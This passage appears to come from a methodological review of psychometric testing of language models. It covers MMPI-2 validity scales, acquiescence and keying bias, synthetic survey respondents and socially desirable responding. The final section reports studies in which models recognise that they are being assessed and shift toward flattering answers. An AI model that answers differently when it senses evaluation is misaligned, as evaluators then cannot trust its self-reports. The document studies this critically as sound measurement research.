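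An evaluator also needs a rule for missing answers. At item 489, on drug and alcohol use, GPT-3.5 refused to go on, although it had already answered other items on the topic. Speed opened a new chat, repeated the instructions and skipped the item. According to the University of Minnesota Press' *Interpretation of MMPI-2 Validity Scales* (2015), blanks lower a person's score on a scale but have little effect on its predictive validity if the person answers at least 90% of its items. With a language model, it makes sense to apply the 90% rule to each scale separately, because refusals may cluster by topic. Six refusals are about 1% of the whole test, but if all six fell on a 15-item scale about drug use, that scale would lose 40% of its items and the model would appear to have less of a drug problem than its answers justify. A reply like "it depends" should also count as a blank, because if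 the test software records it as "false", the profile will include an answer the model didn't give.

The last step is to convert raw scores to T scores. Speed used the human norms for men, because GPT-3.5 had picked "male" in three of five runs of a self-esteem questionnaire. *MindShift* took its norms from its own pool of models instead. The choice of norms can change the score substantially. If people average 4 rare answers with a standard deviation of 3, and models average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, a model that gives 14 has a T score of 83 on the human norms and 60 on the model norms.

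### GPT-3.5's profile in 2023

GPT-3.5 answered "true" to 77% of the statements. The table shows its main scores, how Speed interpreted them, and how a habit of answering "true" would affect each scale.

| Scale | T score | Speed's interpretation | Effect of answering "true" too often |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRIN | 61 | Normal | Little |
| TRIN | 120 (the maximum) | Too many "true" answers, but perhaps not invalidating | Raises it |
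| F | 98 | Severe psychopathology or an invalid test | Raises it |
| Fp | 77 | Within the acceptable range | Raises it |
| L | 35 (the minimum) | Linked to education and a relaxed mind | Lowers it |
| K | 30 (the minimum) | A hint of psychopathology, or mostly "true" answers | Lowers it |
| Schizophrenia | 96 | Severe stress, possible identity crisis | Raises it |
| Hypomania | 85 | Manic behavior | Raises it |
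| Paranoia | 83 | Possible psychotic behavior | Raises it |
| Hysteria | 37 | No worries about health | Lowers it |

The last column follows from the scoring key. All 15 L items and 29 of the 30 K items count when answered "false". Most items on the schizophrenia, hypomania and paranoia scales count when answered "true", and most hysteria items when answered "false". A tendency to favor one answer could therefore account for the direction of every unusual score in the table.

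Speed gives the usual rule that a TRIN score above 80 invalidates the profile, but interpreted the profile anyway because other scales indicated that GPT-3.5 was not answering at random. But that does not rule out fixed answering, since a respondent who marks "true" throughout also passes VRIN.

Speed also suggested that the high TRIN might reflect training text written by a very large number of people. But if GPT-3.5 had answered each item in the voice of a different person, it should also have contradicted itself on similar statements, which would have raised VRIN. Its contradictions on opposite statements would have included many false–false pairs, which cancel out true–true pairs in the TRIN score. A mixture of voices should therefore raise VRIN more than TRIN, which is roughly the reverse of what Speed found.

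The normal VRIN suggests that the items' wording or content influenced some of GPT-3.5's answers. A respondent who answered "true" to a random 77% of the items would contradict itself on about 35% of similar pairs (2 × 0.77 × 0.23), which is a high rate for an attentive respondent. But the profile doesn't show which answers were influenced, so the normal VRIN doesn't make the clinical scores valid.

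Researchers who study people usually discard such profiles. *Relationship between subjective cognitive concerns and objective neurocognitive performance*, a study of medical and psychiatric patients, excluded everyone with an invalid score on the later versions of VRIN or TRIN. Speed wrote that GPT-3.5 showed significant psychopathology "if this profile is valid", and concluded that the model was probably not sentient. But Speed's abstract omits the condition and describes "marked dissociation from reality".

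### What *MindShift* measured

*MindShift* tested several models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Falcon. It scored L, F and K, along with 15 content scales for problems such as anxiety, cynicism and family conflict. It gave each model 100 characters to play, first without a psychological description and then with one of 45 added, three for each content scale. For depression, the "negative" description portrayed a cheerful person, the "weak" one a person with mild depression, and the "strong" one a person with severe depression and suicidal thoughts.

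*MindShift* then checked whether the scores moved in the expected direction. For each character and scale, it tested whether a strong description produced a higher score than a weak one, whether each of these produced a higher score than no description, and whether no description produced a higher score than a negative one. Scores followed the expected order in 91% of these four comparisons for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and 55% for Falcon-7B Instruct. In a separate analysis of the Qwen-2 and Llama-3 families, strong descriptions moved the scores of the large instruction-tuned models in the expected direction 98% to 100% of the time.

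*MindShift* also measured internal consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the answers on a scale rise and fall together across respondents. Alpha was around 0.8 for most models, similar to the values for people. Falcon-7B Instruct answered "true" 96% of the time and failed TRIN, so *MindShift* excluded it. Alpha began to fall above a VRIN of about 60, and models with a VRIN above 80 gave untrustworthy results.

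This is useful as a screen, but it is weak evidence that the validity scales work on models. VRIN counts disagreements between similar items and alpha summarizes how well items agree, so the two should move in opposite directions for almost any respondent. A high alpha doesn't rule out bias, because a tendency to agree with items can also make answers correlate. The cutoff of 80 is also uncertain because it comes from human norms. If *MindShift* standardized VRIN on its pool of models, as it did its other scales, 80 marks a model three standard deviations less consistent than the average model, however inconsistent that average is.

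*MindShift* also did not apply its exclusion throughout. It still reports Falcon-7B Instruct's scores in the results and suggests that instruction tuning may have amplified the traits they measure. A simpler explanation is that Falcon tended to answer "true" regardless of content. Thirteen of the 15 content scales are scored mostly or entirely on "true" answers, and Falcon scored between 57 and 64 on all 13. It scored 47 on Social Discomfort, whose key is nearly balanced, and 43 on Health Concerns, which is scored mostly on "false" answers. Its L and K scores were 38 and 36.

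The base version of Qwen2.5-72B has almost the same profile, scoring 53 to 63 on those thirteen scales, 50 on Social Discomfort, 45 on Health Concerns, 38 on L and 39 on K. *MindShift* did not exclude this model. Its answers may be less one-sided than Falcon's, but anyone interpreting its cynicism score of 62 should first check how often it answered "true".

### Following a description is not having a trait

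*MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is a valid tool for assessing the personality traits of language models. Its main argument is that scores rise and fall in line with the added descriptions. This rules out some failures, because a model that ignored the statements, or could not connect them with the description, would not produce the right shifts.

However, the added descriptions are close to the content of the scales. The strong description for fears mentions the dark and heights, and the one for family problems describes hostile relatives and a wish to run away from home. A model that endorses statements about fears or an unhappy home has understood the description and applied it. An actor who fills in the MMPI as Hamlet would pass the same test without revealing anything about their own mood. *MindShift* checked its descriptions independently of the MMPI scores, but only by asking Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct,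 one of the models it tested, to rank them.

In *Uno studio sulle abilità di ChatGPT a simulare depressione*, Battista, Curci and colleagues (2024) asked people and ChatGPT to feign depression on the MMPI-2. Both presented depressive symptoms, but the validity scales detected the faking, especially in ChatGPT's answers. A person's depression can be real or feigned, but for a model, "I feel like I have severe depression" and "pretend to be depressed" are both instructions to produce depressed answers. *MindShift* counts the resulting scores as evidence of validity, while Battista and colleagues count them as malingering.

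The role can also build up over a longer conversation. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients for up to four weeks. They asked the models about their early history and fears, then gave them standard self-report questionnaires. Scores obtained this way describe the model in the role of a client. Attributing them to the model itself would require evidence that they persist without the role.

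*MindShift* also has some evidence that does not depend on the added descriptions. Models with higher K scores gave longer answers on two question-answering benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.74 and 0.81. On one of the benchmarks, models with higher depression scores changed their answers more often when the prompt became rude (0.78). This evidence is the right kind because it connects the questionnaire with other behavior. But the reported p-values correspond to only about 11 models, and with 18 scales compared against several behaviors, some high correlations will appear by chance. K is also close to a count of "false" answers, so it may reflect how readily a model agrees rather than how defensive it is.

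### Norms, bodies and leaked test items

Human norms cause the least trouble for VRIN and TRIN, because an evaluator can interpret the raw number of contradictions without them. F and Fp depend on norms completely, and the MMPI-2's normative sample took the test in the mid-1980s. Ben-Porath and Tellegen say that probably nobody in that sample had heard of the internet. Old norms can mislead even when people take the test. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* compared Canadian university students tested in 2024 and 2025 with that test's 1990 American norms, and 25% of the students scored 70 or higher on NIM, its scale for overly negative self-description. If the norms still fitted and scores followed a bell curve, about 2% would have.

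Denying a common fault, such as losing one's temper, raises the L and K scores whether or not the denial is accurate. Such a denial would be self-flattering from a person but could be true of a language model.

Items about the body cause a different problem. A model that answers literally might mark "false" for both "I often get headaches" and "My digestion is good", because it has neither a head nor a stomach. The second answer counts as a health complaint. If TRIN pairs two such statements as opposites, answering "false" to both also moves the TRIN score toward the "false" end. Prompting the model to pretend to be human avoids this, but then the model has to invent the symptoms. Speed dropped a questionnaire on sensation seeking because it focused on bodily risks, but kept the MMPI-2, which has whole scales about physical health.

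In *MindShift*, adding the descriptions hardly changed the Health Concerns scores. The average shift for Mixtral-8x7B Instruct was 0.14, compared with 0.60 for depression, and for Qwen-2 72B it was 0.04, compared with 0.48 for depression. The wording may be part of the reason, because the strong description presents the character as a hypochondriac and then moves on to ambition and social conventions without naming any symptoms.

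Test items in the training data could make any of the scales easier to pass. A model that has learned which statements belong together can lower its VRIN by answering consistently. If it has also learned the scoring key, it can avoid the answers that raise F or L. *MindShift* argues that the MMPI reduces bias because respondents can't tell what its questions are for, but this assumes they haven't read about the test. Speed thought contamination was unlikely to matter much because many of the questionnaires are hard to find and GPT-3.5's scores varied between sessions. This variation is weak evidence, since a model can recall a test and still answer it differently each time. The contamination study described earlier also found that models could recall items from other well-known inventories.

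### What a failed or passed scale permits one to say

If a model fails VRIN or TRIN, evaluators should not interpret its other scores from that run. They cannot tell from the failure alone what caused it.

A high score on F, Fp, L or K shows only that the model gave answers that are rare among people, or denied common faults. To call this exaggeration or lying, an evaluator would need to know the accurate answers, and for many items no one has settled what an accurate answer from a language model would be.

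A pass means only that the scale did not detect its particular kind of distortion under those conditions. A model that consistently plays a depressed vegetarian may pass both inconsistency scales, but its depression score will describe the character it is playing. A pass also does not carry over to a later version of the model or a different prompt. When Speed tried to repeat the MMPI-2 less than seven weeks after the first run, GPT-3.5 began refusing to pretend that it was not an AI, and Speed gave up at item 190.

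## Separating a trait from a preference for one end of the scale

A high TRIN score shows that a respondent favored one answer, but not what the other scores would have been without that habit. An evaluator can estimate the trait and the habit separately if the questionnaire has enough forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Meyer and colleagues did this for 56 language models and found that most of the variation between the models came from the habit.

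### Two averages, two estimates

Their measurement model treats the answer of respondent *i* to item *j* as a sum:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a scale from 1 to 5), and θ is the respondent's trait on the same scale. The keying *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The directional response bias *b* is positive for a respondent who favors the upper end and negative for one who favors the lower end. The last term is noise.

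Over many items the noise averages out. The mean answer to the forward-keyed items is then θ + *b*, and the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, before any recoding, is 2*m* − θ + *b*. The trait moves the two means in opposite directions, while the bias moves both the same way. Subtracting one mean from the other therefore removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

$$\hat{\theta}_i = m + \frac{\bar{R}_{f,i} - \bar{R}_{r,i}}{2} \qquad\qquad \hat{b}_i = \frac{\bar{R}_{f,i} + \bar{R}_{r,i}}{2} - m$$

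Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the forward-keyed items of an anxiety scale and 3.8 on the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, just above the midpoint, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. On the forward-keyed items alone, the model would score 4.2 and look very anxious. On the reverse-keyed items alone, recoded so that a high score still means anxiety, it would score 6 − 3.8 = 2.2 and look calm. The gap between these two scores is twice the bias.

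The estimates assume that the two sets of items state the trait and its opposite equally strongly. If they don't, sensible answers can look like bias. A moderately sociable person would reject both "I go out every night" and "I never leave the house", and the formula would count this as a preference for the lower end. Language models could also reject both because these items, like many others, only apply to someone with a body. A nonzero *b* therefore shows that the answers moved in the same direction under both keyings, but an evaluator has to look at the items to find out why.

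### What separates 56 models

The first part of the study used the IPIP-NEO-300, a public-domain questionnaire with 300 items on the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues compared the 56 models, 46 open-weight and 10 proprietary, with 20,993 people who had taken the same test. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed.

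If trait and bias are independent, the covariance between the forward and reverse means across respondents is the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait. The correlation ρ between the two means is therefore negative when respondents differ mainly in the trait, and positive when they differ mainly in bias. It also gives the share of the variation that comes from bias:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

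For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the variation between people and 84% of the variation between models. Across the five traits, bias accounted for 9% to 16% for people and 81% to 90% for models. Five of the models had given the same answer to all 300 items. Without them, the correlations among models were still between +0.55 and +0.74, which means bias accounted for 78% to 87% of the variation.

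These percentages describe differences between models, not how much of each answer is due to bias. The share can be high because the biases are large or because the models barely differ in the trait. If the traits of a group of models had a standard deviation of 0.1 and their biases one of 0.25, bias would account for 86% of the variation, even though a typical bias would be only a quarter of a point. The questionnaire would rank these models poorly but still describe each one roughly correctly. Evaluators should report the size of each model's bias along with the share.

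### Why one-way keying inflates reliability

The measurement model also explains how bias can raise Cronbach's alpha and item-rest correlations.

After recoding, a forward-keyed item equals θ + *b* plus noise, and a reverse-keyed item equals θ − *b* plus noise. The covariance between two items is the trait variance plus the bias variance if they have the same keying, and the trait variance minus the bias variance if they have opposite keying. If every item has the same keying, the bias variance adds to every covariance and never cancels out.

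Take two invented groups of respondents. In both, each item has a variance of 1, of which 0.4 is noise. In the first group the trait contributes 0.5 and bias 0.1, and in the second group the figures are the other way round. On a ten-item scale, the statistics come out as follows:

| | Ten forward-keyed items: item-rest correlation | Ten forward-keyed items: alpha | Five of each keying: item-rest correlation | Five of each keying: alpha |
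|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly trait | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mostly bias | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.32 |

Neither statistic distinguishes the two groups when all items are keyed in the same direction, but both fall sharply in the second group when the keying is balanced. If the respondents did not differ in the trait, the average correlation between items on the balanced scale would be slightly negative, and so would alpha.

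Meyer and colleagues tested this prediction on the five personality scales and 24 measures of risk-taking that 1,507 people had also completed. The risk measures included behavioral tasks such as choosing between lotteries, where keying works the same way. If the risky lottery is sometimes option A and sometimes option B, a respondent who seeks risk will switch letters, while one who prefers the letter B will keep choosing B. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average inter-item correlation was 0.61 and alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and on one task alpha was −0.52.

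For the models, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated −0.95 with the average inter-item correlation across the 29 instruments. Differences in the instruments' content could have contributed to this, but the same instruments produced a correlation of only −0.41 among people. The models' correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95 when Meyer and colleagues varied the order of the options, kept earlier items in view, or took answers from the models' token probabilities instead of their text. Misreading "not" doesn't explain the bias, since dropping the reverse-keyed personality items that contain a negation changed the correlations between forward and reverse means by at most 0.08.

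If most of a scale's items are keyed the same way, as they are in most *MindShift* scales, a high alpha is not evidence that a language model has the trait.

### Weaker bias in proprietary models, and other limits

The proprietary models were less biased than the open-weight ones. The proprietary models' typical bias was no larger than the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but about twice as large on openness and extraversion. Averaged over all the instruments with both kinds of item, the bias index was 0.23 for proprietary models and 0.48 for open-weight models. It was 0.09 for the average answers of all the people, although averaging hides individual biases. Among the open-weight models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, bias fell only slightly with size, and the trend was not significant for any trait.

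Ten proprietary models are too few to estimate separately how much of their variation is bias, and Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive. They also note that they included no base models, covered only personality and risk, and used an equation that leaves out item difficulty and habits such as choosing the midpoint.

The cause of the bias is also unknown. Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, which is not what we would expect if training had simply made them agreeable. Each model's bias was fairly stable across similar questionnaires, which rules out pure noise. It was less stable between questionnaires and behavioral tasks, so an evaluator can't measure a model's bias on one and subtract it from scores on the other.

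### Do language models tend to agree?

In surveys of people, agreement bias is usually estimated at around 10%, but studies of language models disagree about its direction. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of ideological mimicry, cites Dentella and colleagues' 2023 report of acquiescence and adds open-text questions because they have no "agree" option. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models on 2,578 pairs of survey questions in 2024 and found that the models generally did not show human-like response biases.

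In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) argues that the test by Tjuatja's team was a weak test of acquiescence, because only 176 of its questions concerned it and the test used phrases like "wouldn't you say", which make both "yes" and "no" ambiguous. Braun gave five models nearly 38,000 question variations based on English, German and Polish legal texts. In a neutral version, for example, Braun asked whether a clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions were "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?".

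In English, the models answered "no" in the plain yes/no version 31% to 203% more often than they gave the equivalent answer in the neutral version. Four of the five models also answered "no" more often in the "disagree" version, where "no" means that the clause *is* valid. Braun concluded that the models favor the word "no" regardless of its meaning, but found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

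However, Braun's comparison for the "disagree" version does not match answers by meaning. Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" 1,390 times in this version, and Braun compares this with the 479 times it chose the second option ("void") in the neutral version. But "no" in the "disagree" version stands for the first option, which the model chose 2,915 times in the neutral version. Compared with that count, the model chose the first option less often in the "disagree" version, and the same is true of all five models.

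The "agree" and "disagree" versions form a balanced pair, so the bias formula applies to them directly. A model with no preference for either word should answer "yes" to the two versions in shares that add up to 100%. Braun's English counts give these results:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Bias toward "yes", in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +13 |
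| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +14 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +15 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −1 |

By this measure, four of the five models lean toward "yes" in English and GPT-4o is almost neutral. All five lean toward "yes" in Polish, by 3 to 31 points, and the German results are mixed. In English, every model also chose the second option more often in all the reworded versions than in the neutral one. The neutral version always listed the first option first, so a preference for whatever comes first could explain this. These figures don't support a general preference for "no", but they don't prove that the models prefer to agree either, because a model that sometimes misread "disagree" as "agree" could produce similar totals.

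*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found strong biases toward "yes" in some models and toward "no" in others, which fits the two-sided pattern that Meyer and colleagues describe. Its scoring rule exposes such biases by computing accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no", then taking the lower of the two. A model that always answers "yes" scores 0, though its ordinary accuracy on a balanced test would be 50%.

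### Synthetic survey respondents

Bias matters in a different way when researchers use models in place of survey participants. In an audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 37 models answered as Lithuanian employees, and two of the questionnaires had reverse-keyed items. The audit's acquiescence index is the bias formula on a scale from 0 to 1. The models scored an average of 0.24 human standard deviations higher than the employees, with a range from −0.54 to +1.26, and 29 of them leaned toward agreement.

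The first version of the audit reported a much larger shift for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.29 standard deviations rather than the corrected 0.21. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Probable but Not Valid*, trace the original figure to two errors. The index subtracted the reverse mean from the forward mean, which measures the trait rather than the bias. The analysis also compared recoded human answers with unrecoded model answers.

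A small average shift is compatible with the large share of bias that Meyer and colleagues found, because their percentages describe differences between models, and biases in opposite directions largely cancel in an average. The audit also gave each model descriptions of different people, so the answers could be expected to vary with content. In all 31 models that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested repeatedly, answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items correlated negatively, as they do among people.

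The follow-up paper adds newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, bringing the number of text-generating models to 47. It also tests 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. Their acquiescence shifts ranged from −0.27 to +3.54 human standard deviations, but similar shifts had different causes. Solar Decide Flash agreed much more than people did with both kinds of item. Microsoft-Decision-1 agreed slightly less than people with forward-keyed items and far more with reverse-keyed ones. On "I usually resist new ideas", it averaged 3.86 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.86 for people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that it answered most negated statements as if they were positive. The bias formula gives a high value in both cases, so an evaluator needs to look at the forward and reverse means separately to distinguish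 them.

The synthetic samples also looked more reliable than the real one. In the original audit, alpha was above the human value in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale, by a median of 0.05. But the synthetic samples were poor substitutes for real data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used each one to build a formula that predicts work performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested the formula on real employees. A formula built from other employees' answers explained 28% of the variance in performance. The formulas built from synthetic samples did worse, on average, than predicting the mean score for everyone.

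### Habits that balanced keying misses

Balanced keying detects a preference for one end of the scale, but other response habits do not affect *b*. Suppose accurate answers would be 1 on every forward-keyed item and 5 on every reverse-keyed item. A model that avoids both ends of the scale answers 2 and 4 instead. The formulas give it a trait of 2 and a bias of 0, although every answer is wrong. A model that always answers 3 also has a bias of 0, and its scores look like those of a moderate respondent.

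In the follow-up to the audit, the median text-generating model chose an end of the scale for 3% of its answers, compared with 27% for people, and the midpoint for 38%, compared with 21% for people. Newer models were no better. The typical spread of their answers to an item was 46% of the human value, compared with 56% for older models.

Avoiding the ends of the scale also distorts comparisons between a model and groups of people. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) illustrates this with an artificial respondent that has no opinions and always chooses the midpoint. A midpoint answer is half as far from a 2 or a 4 as from a 1 or a 5, so this respondent seems to share the values of whichever groups answer most moderately. The midpoint is also ambiguous, because people use it both when their opinion is middling and when they are undecided. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) therefore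 omits the middle category for polarizing political topics but lets models decline to answer.

Avoiding a single response category can do as much damage as preferring one end of the scale. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) tested whether synthetic answers could replace a pilot study for a new questionnaire. They used 14 items, half about personal computers and half about mobile devices, from a South Korean survey of 6,245 adults. The items asked, on a four-point scale, whether respondents could do tasks such as sending a file without help. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b then answered the same items in the role of 1,300 invented people whose age, education, region and sex matched the population.

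Alpha was 0.944 for the model and 0.965 for real people on the computer items, and almost identical on the mobile items (0.937 and 0.938). But real people chose the lowest category, "not at all", for 21.5% of the computer items and 13.7% of the mobile items, while the model chose it for 0.2% and 0.3%. Of the real people, 14.2% chose it for every computer item, while none of the invented people did.

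Alpha missed this because of how it is calculated. For *k* items,

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right)$$

Without the people at the bottom of the scale, both the sum of the item variances and the variance of the total score shrink. On the computer items, they were 45% and 41% of their human values. Alpha depends on the ratio between them, which hardly changed, so alpha hardly changed either.

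Song and Hong found the problem by comparing the answers with a Rasch model, which is similar to the two-parameter model described earlier but gives all items the same discrimination. For items with several categories, it also includes thresholds, the points at which two neighboring categories are equally likely. Song and Hong estimated the items' difficulties and thresholds from the human answers, held them fixed, and placed the invented people on the same scale. The invented people's average for computer skills was 2.4 units higher than the human average, or about 0.6 human standard deviations. On 12 of the 14 items, their answers also varied less around the expected value than the Rasch model predicts.

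These errors would have led a developer with only the synthetic data to make bad decisions. Because hardly any responses fell in the lowest category, the developer would have merged it with the next one up, and would also have added harder items. When Song and Hong merged those two categories in the human data, 25.8% of people got the lowest possible computer score, and the scale became worse at telling people apart.

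They also tried three remedies. Removing an instruction against stereotyping and reversing the order of the categories made almost no difference. Giving the model details about each person's devices and internet use raised the share of lowest-category answers to about 1.3%, still less than a tenth of the human rate. Even when a description stated that the person had not used the internet in the past month, the model chose the lowest category for only 17% of the computer items, compared with 78% for people in that situation. The problem was therefore at least partly how the model used the categories, not just a lack of information about the person. The study covers one model and one questionnaire, so the rates may differ elsewhere, but it shows that alpha can be high even when a category is empty.

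Balanced keying also misses answers that depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models several political questionnaires, sometimes adding a sentence in which the user claimed to be a conservative Republican. The models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 strongly partisan questions without that sentence, and on 14% to 43% with it. A model that adapts this way responds to the content of each item, so the formulas count the shift as a change in the trait. Balanced keying misses socially desirable responding for the same reason.

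### Steps for a balanced questionnaire

1. **Write the items in two equal sets.** Each trait needs as many reverse-keyed as forward-keyed items, and the two sets should be similarly strong. Avoid simply inserting "not", and leave out items that presuppose a body unless the model is playing a person. In choice tasks, put the option that indicates the trait under each label and in each position equally often. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reversing the answer scale on half the items might also work, but they have not tested it.

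2. **Ask each item with the options in both orders.** *Psychometric Item Validation Using Virtual Respondents with Trait-Response Mediators* (2025) does this and averages the two answers. Averaging cancels a preference for the first or last option, but not a preference for the word "agree", so it does not replace reverse-keyed items. Sometimes little remains after such a correction. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites a finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that answers to political surveys can become statistically random.

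3. **Save the raw answers and check the keying.** Keep the recoded answers in a separate column. Then look at an item to which most respondents give a predictable answer, as Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė recommend. If people average 1.9 on "I usually resist new ideas" and the file has 4.1, the file contains recoded answers.

4. **Calculate the trait and the bias for each model.** Report the forward and reverse means too, because they help to distinguish general agreement from misread negations. If two models change places when only the forward-keyed or only the reverse-keyed items count, the questionnaire does not support ranking them.

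5. **Estimate the share of bias across models.** This takes many models. For the 56 models in the study by Meyer and colleagues, the neuroticism correlation of 0.68 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.51 to 0.80. With ten models, the same correlation would have an interval from about 0.09 to 0.92, which would put the share of bias anywhere from 54% to 96%.

6. **Calculate alpha and the item-rest correlations on the balanced set.** If they are high only when the forward-keyed items stand alone, they reflect the bias.

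7. **Count how often each category appears.** Report the share of answers at the ends and at the midpoint, and the share of respondents who gave the lowest or highest answer to every item. If human data exist, compare these figures and the spread of each item with them. A category that people use and the model avoids is a reason to distrust the synthetic answers, and not a reason to remove the category.

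8. **Score two artificial respondents in the same way.** One always chooses the midpoint and the other answers at random. A result that either of them can reproduce is not evidence of a trait or an opinion.

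## Testing for socially desirable answers and comparing self-reports with behaviour

Balanced keying doesn't remove socially desirable responding, because it moves the answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions, just as a real trait does. For example, an agreeableness scale might include "I respect others" and the reverse-keyed "I get back at others". If a model's accurate answers on a five-point scale would be 3.5 and 2.5, the formulas give a trait score of 3.5 and a bias score of 0. If the model instead picks the admirable answers, 5 and 1, the trait score rises to 5 and the bias score stays at 0, so all of the distortion is counted as trait.

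Psychologists have written questionnaires to detect socially desirable answering in people, but like the clinical L scale, these treat claims that may be true of a chatbot as signs of it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) gives the example "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake" from the Marlowe-Crowne Social Desirability Scale. A flattering personality profile is ambiguous for the same reason. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. GPT-5 may have chosen admirable answers, or its output may really be more orderly and even-tempered than most people's.

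In symbols, a balanced questionnaire estimates

$$\hat{\theta} = \theta + d\,s$$

where θ is the trait, *s* is how strongly the respondent leans toward admirable answers, and *d* is +1 for traits that people admire and −1 for neuroticism. One administration can't separate θ from *s*. Evaluators therefore change something that should affect *s* but not θ, and measure how far the estimate moves. This shows how much *s* changed, but not how large it was to begin with.

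### Asking for honesty, then for a good impression

One way to change *s* is to give the same questionnaire twice with different instructions. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, did this with nine models, three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Each model played 50 invented people. Okada and colleagues randomly drew five trait scores for each person, correlated as they are in human data, and turned the scores into descriptions with words such as "a bit" or "extremely". One prompt asked the model to answer as honestly as possible in that role, and the other asked it to present itself in the best possible light.

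They measured the effect by dividing the average shift by the standard deviation of the shifts across the 50 personas:

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean}(\hat{\theta}_{\text{good impression}} - \hat{\theta}_{\text{honest}})}{\text{SD}(\hat{\theta}_{\text{good impression}} - \hat{\theta}_{\text{honest}})}$$

They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so a positive value always means a move in the desirable direction. A small average shift can give a large *d* if the shift hardly varies between personas. An average shift of 0.2 gives a *d* of 2 if the standard deviation of the shifts is 0.1, but only 0.5 if it is 0.4.

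When the models rated one statement at a time, scores for all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted in the desirable direction by a statistically significant amount. This shows that ordinary rating scales are easy to fake, but not that models fake their answers without being told to. A shift of zero would also be ambiguous, because a model that already gives the most desirable answers under the honest instruction cannot make them more desirable.

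### Making the assessment more or less obvious

An evaluator can also keep the instructions fixed and vary how easily the model can recognize the questionnaire. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues, 2024) did this by splitting a 100-item personality questionnaire into batches of different sizes and starting a new conversation for each batch. As the batch grew from one item to 20, GPT-4's conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20 and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Its average shift across the five traits was 1.20 human standard deviations. Between one item and ten, the shift was 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 and 0.18 for the older Llama 2.

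Salecha and colleagues attribute this to models recognizing the assessment. Given five items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 saw only one item, telling it that it was completing such a survey shifted its answers about as much as showing it five items together. This is better evidence for their explanation than the effect of batch size, because it barely lengthens the prompt.

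Acquiescence, a tendency to agree with items whatever they say, doesn't fully explain the result. Growing acquiescence would fit the drop in the shift to 0.54 standard deviations when every item was reverse-keyed. But it should also have made the standard mix of items shift less than an all-forward version, and the standard mix shifted slightly more (1.22 against 1.15).

Later work found similar shifts on health questionnaires. In *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026), four OpenAI models from 2024 answered as a random member of the public, with the items shown either one at a time or all together. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the items appeared together. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, but its alcohol score rose from 2.5 to 5.2.

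O'Malley notes that the longer prompt could have had this effect even if the model did not recognize that it was being assessed, for instance by encouraging a more clinical style of answer. The baseline is also doubtful. People in the general population score about 3 on the depression questionnaire, so a score of 17.5 poorly represents a random member of the public, and the fall to 5.6 brought the answers closer to a typical person's. Answers can therefore become more socially desirable without becoming less accurate. O'Malley suggests keeping the prompt the same length, with neutral filler items if necessary, and varying only the signs that it is an assessment.

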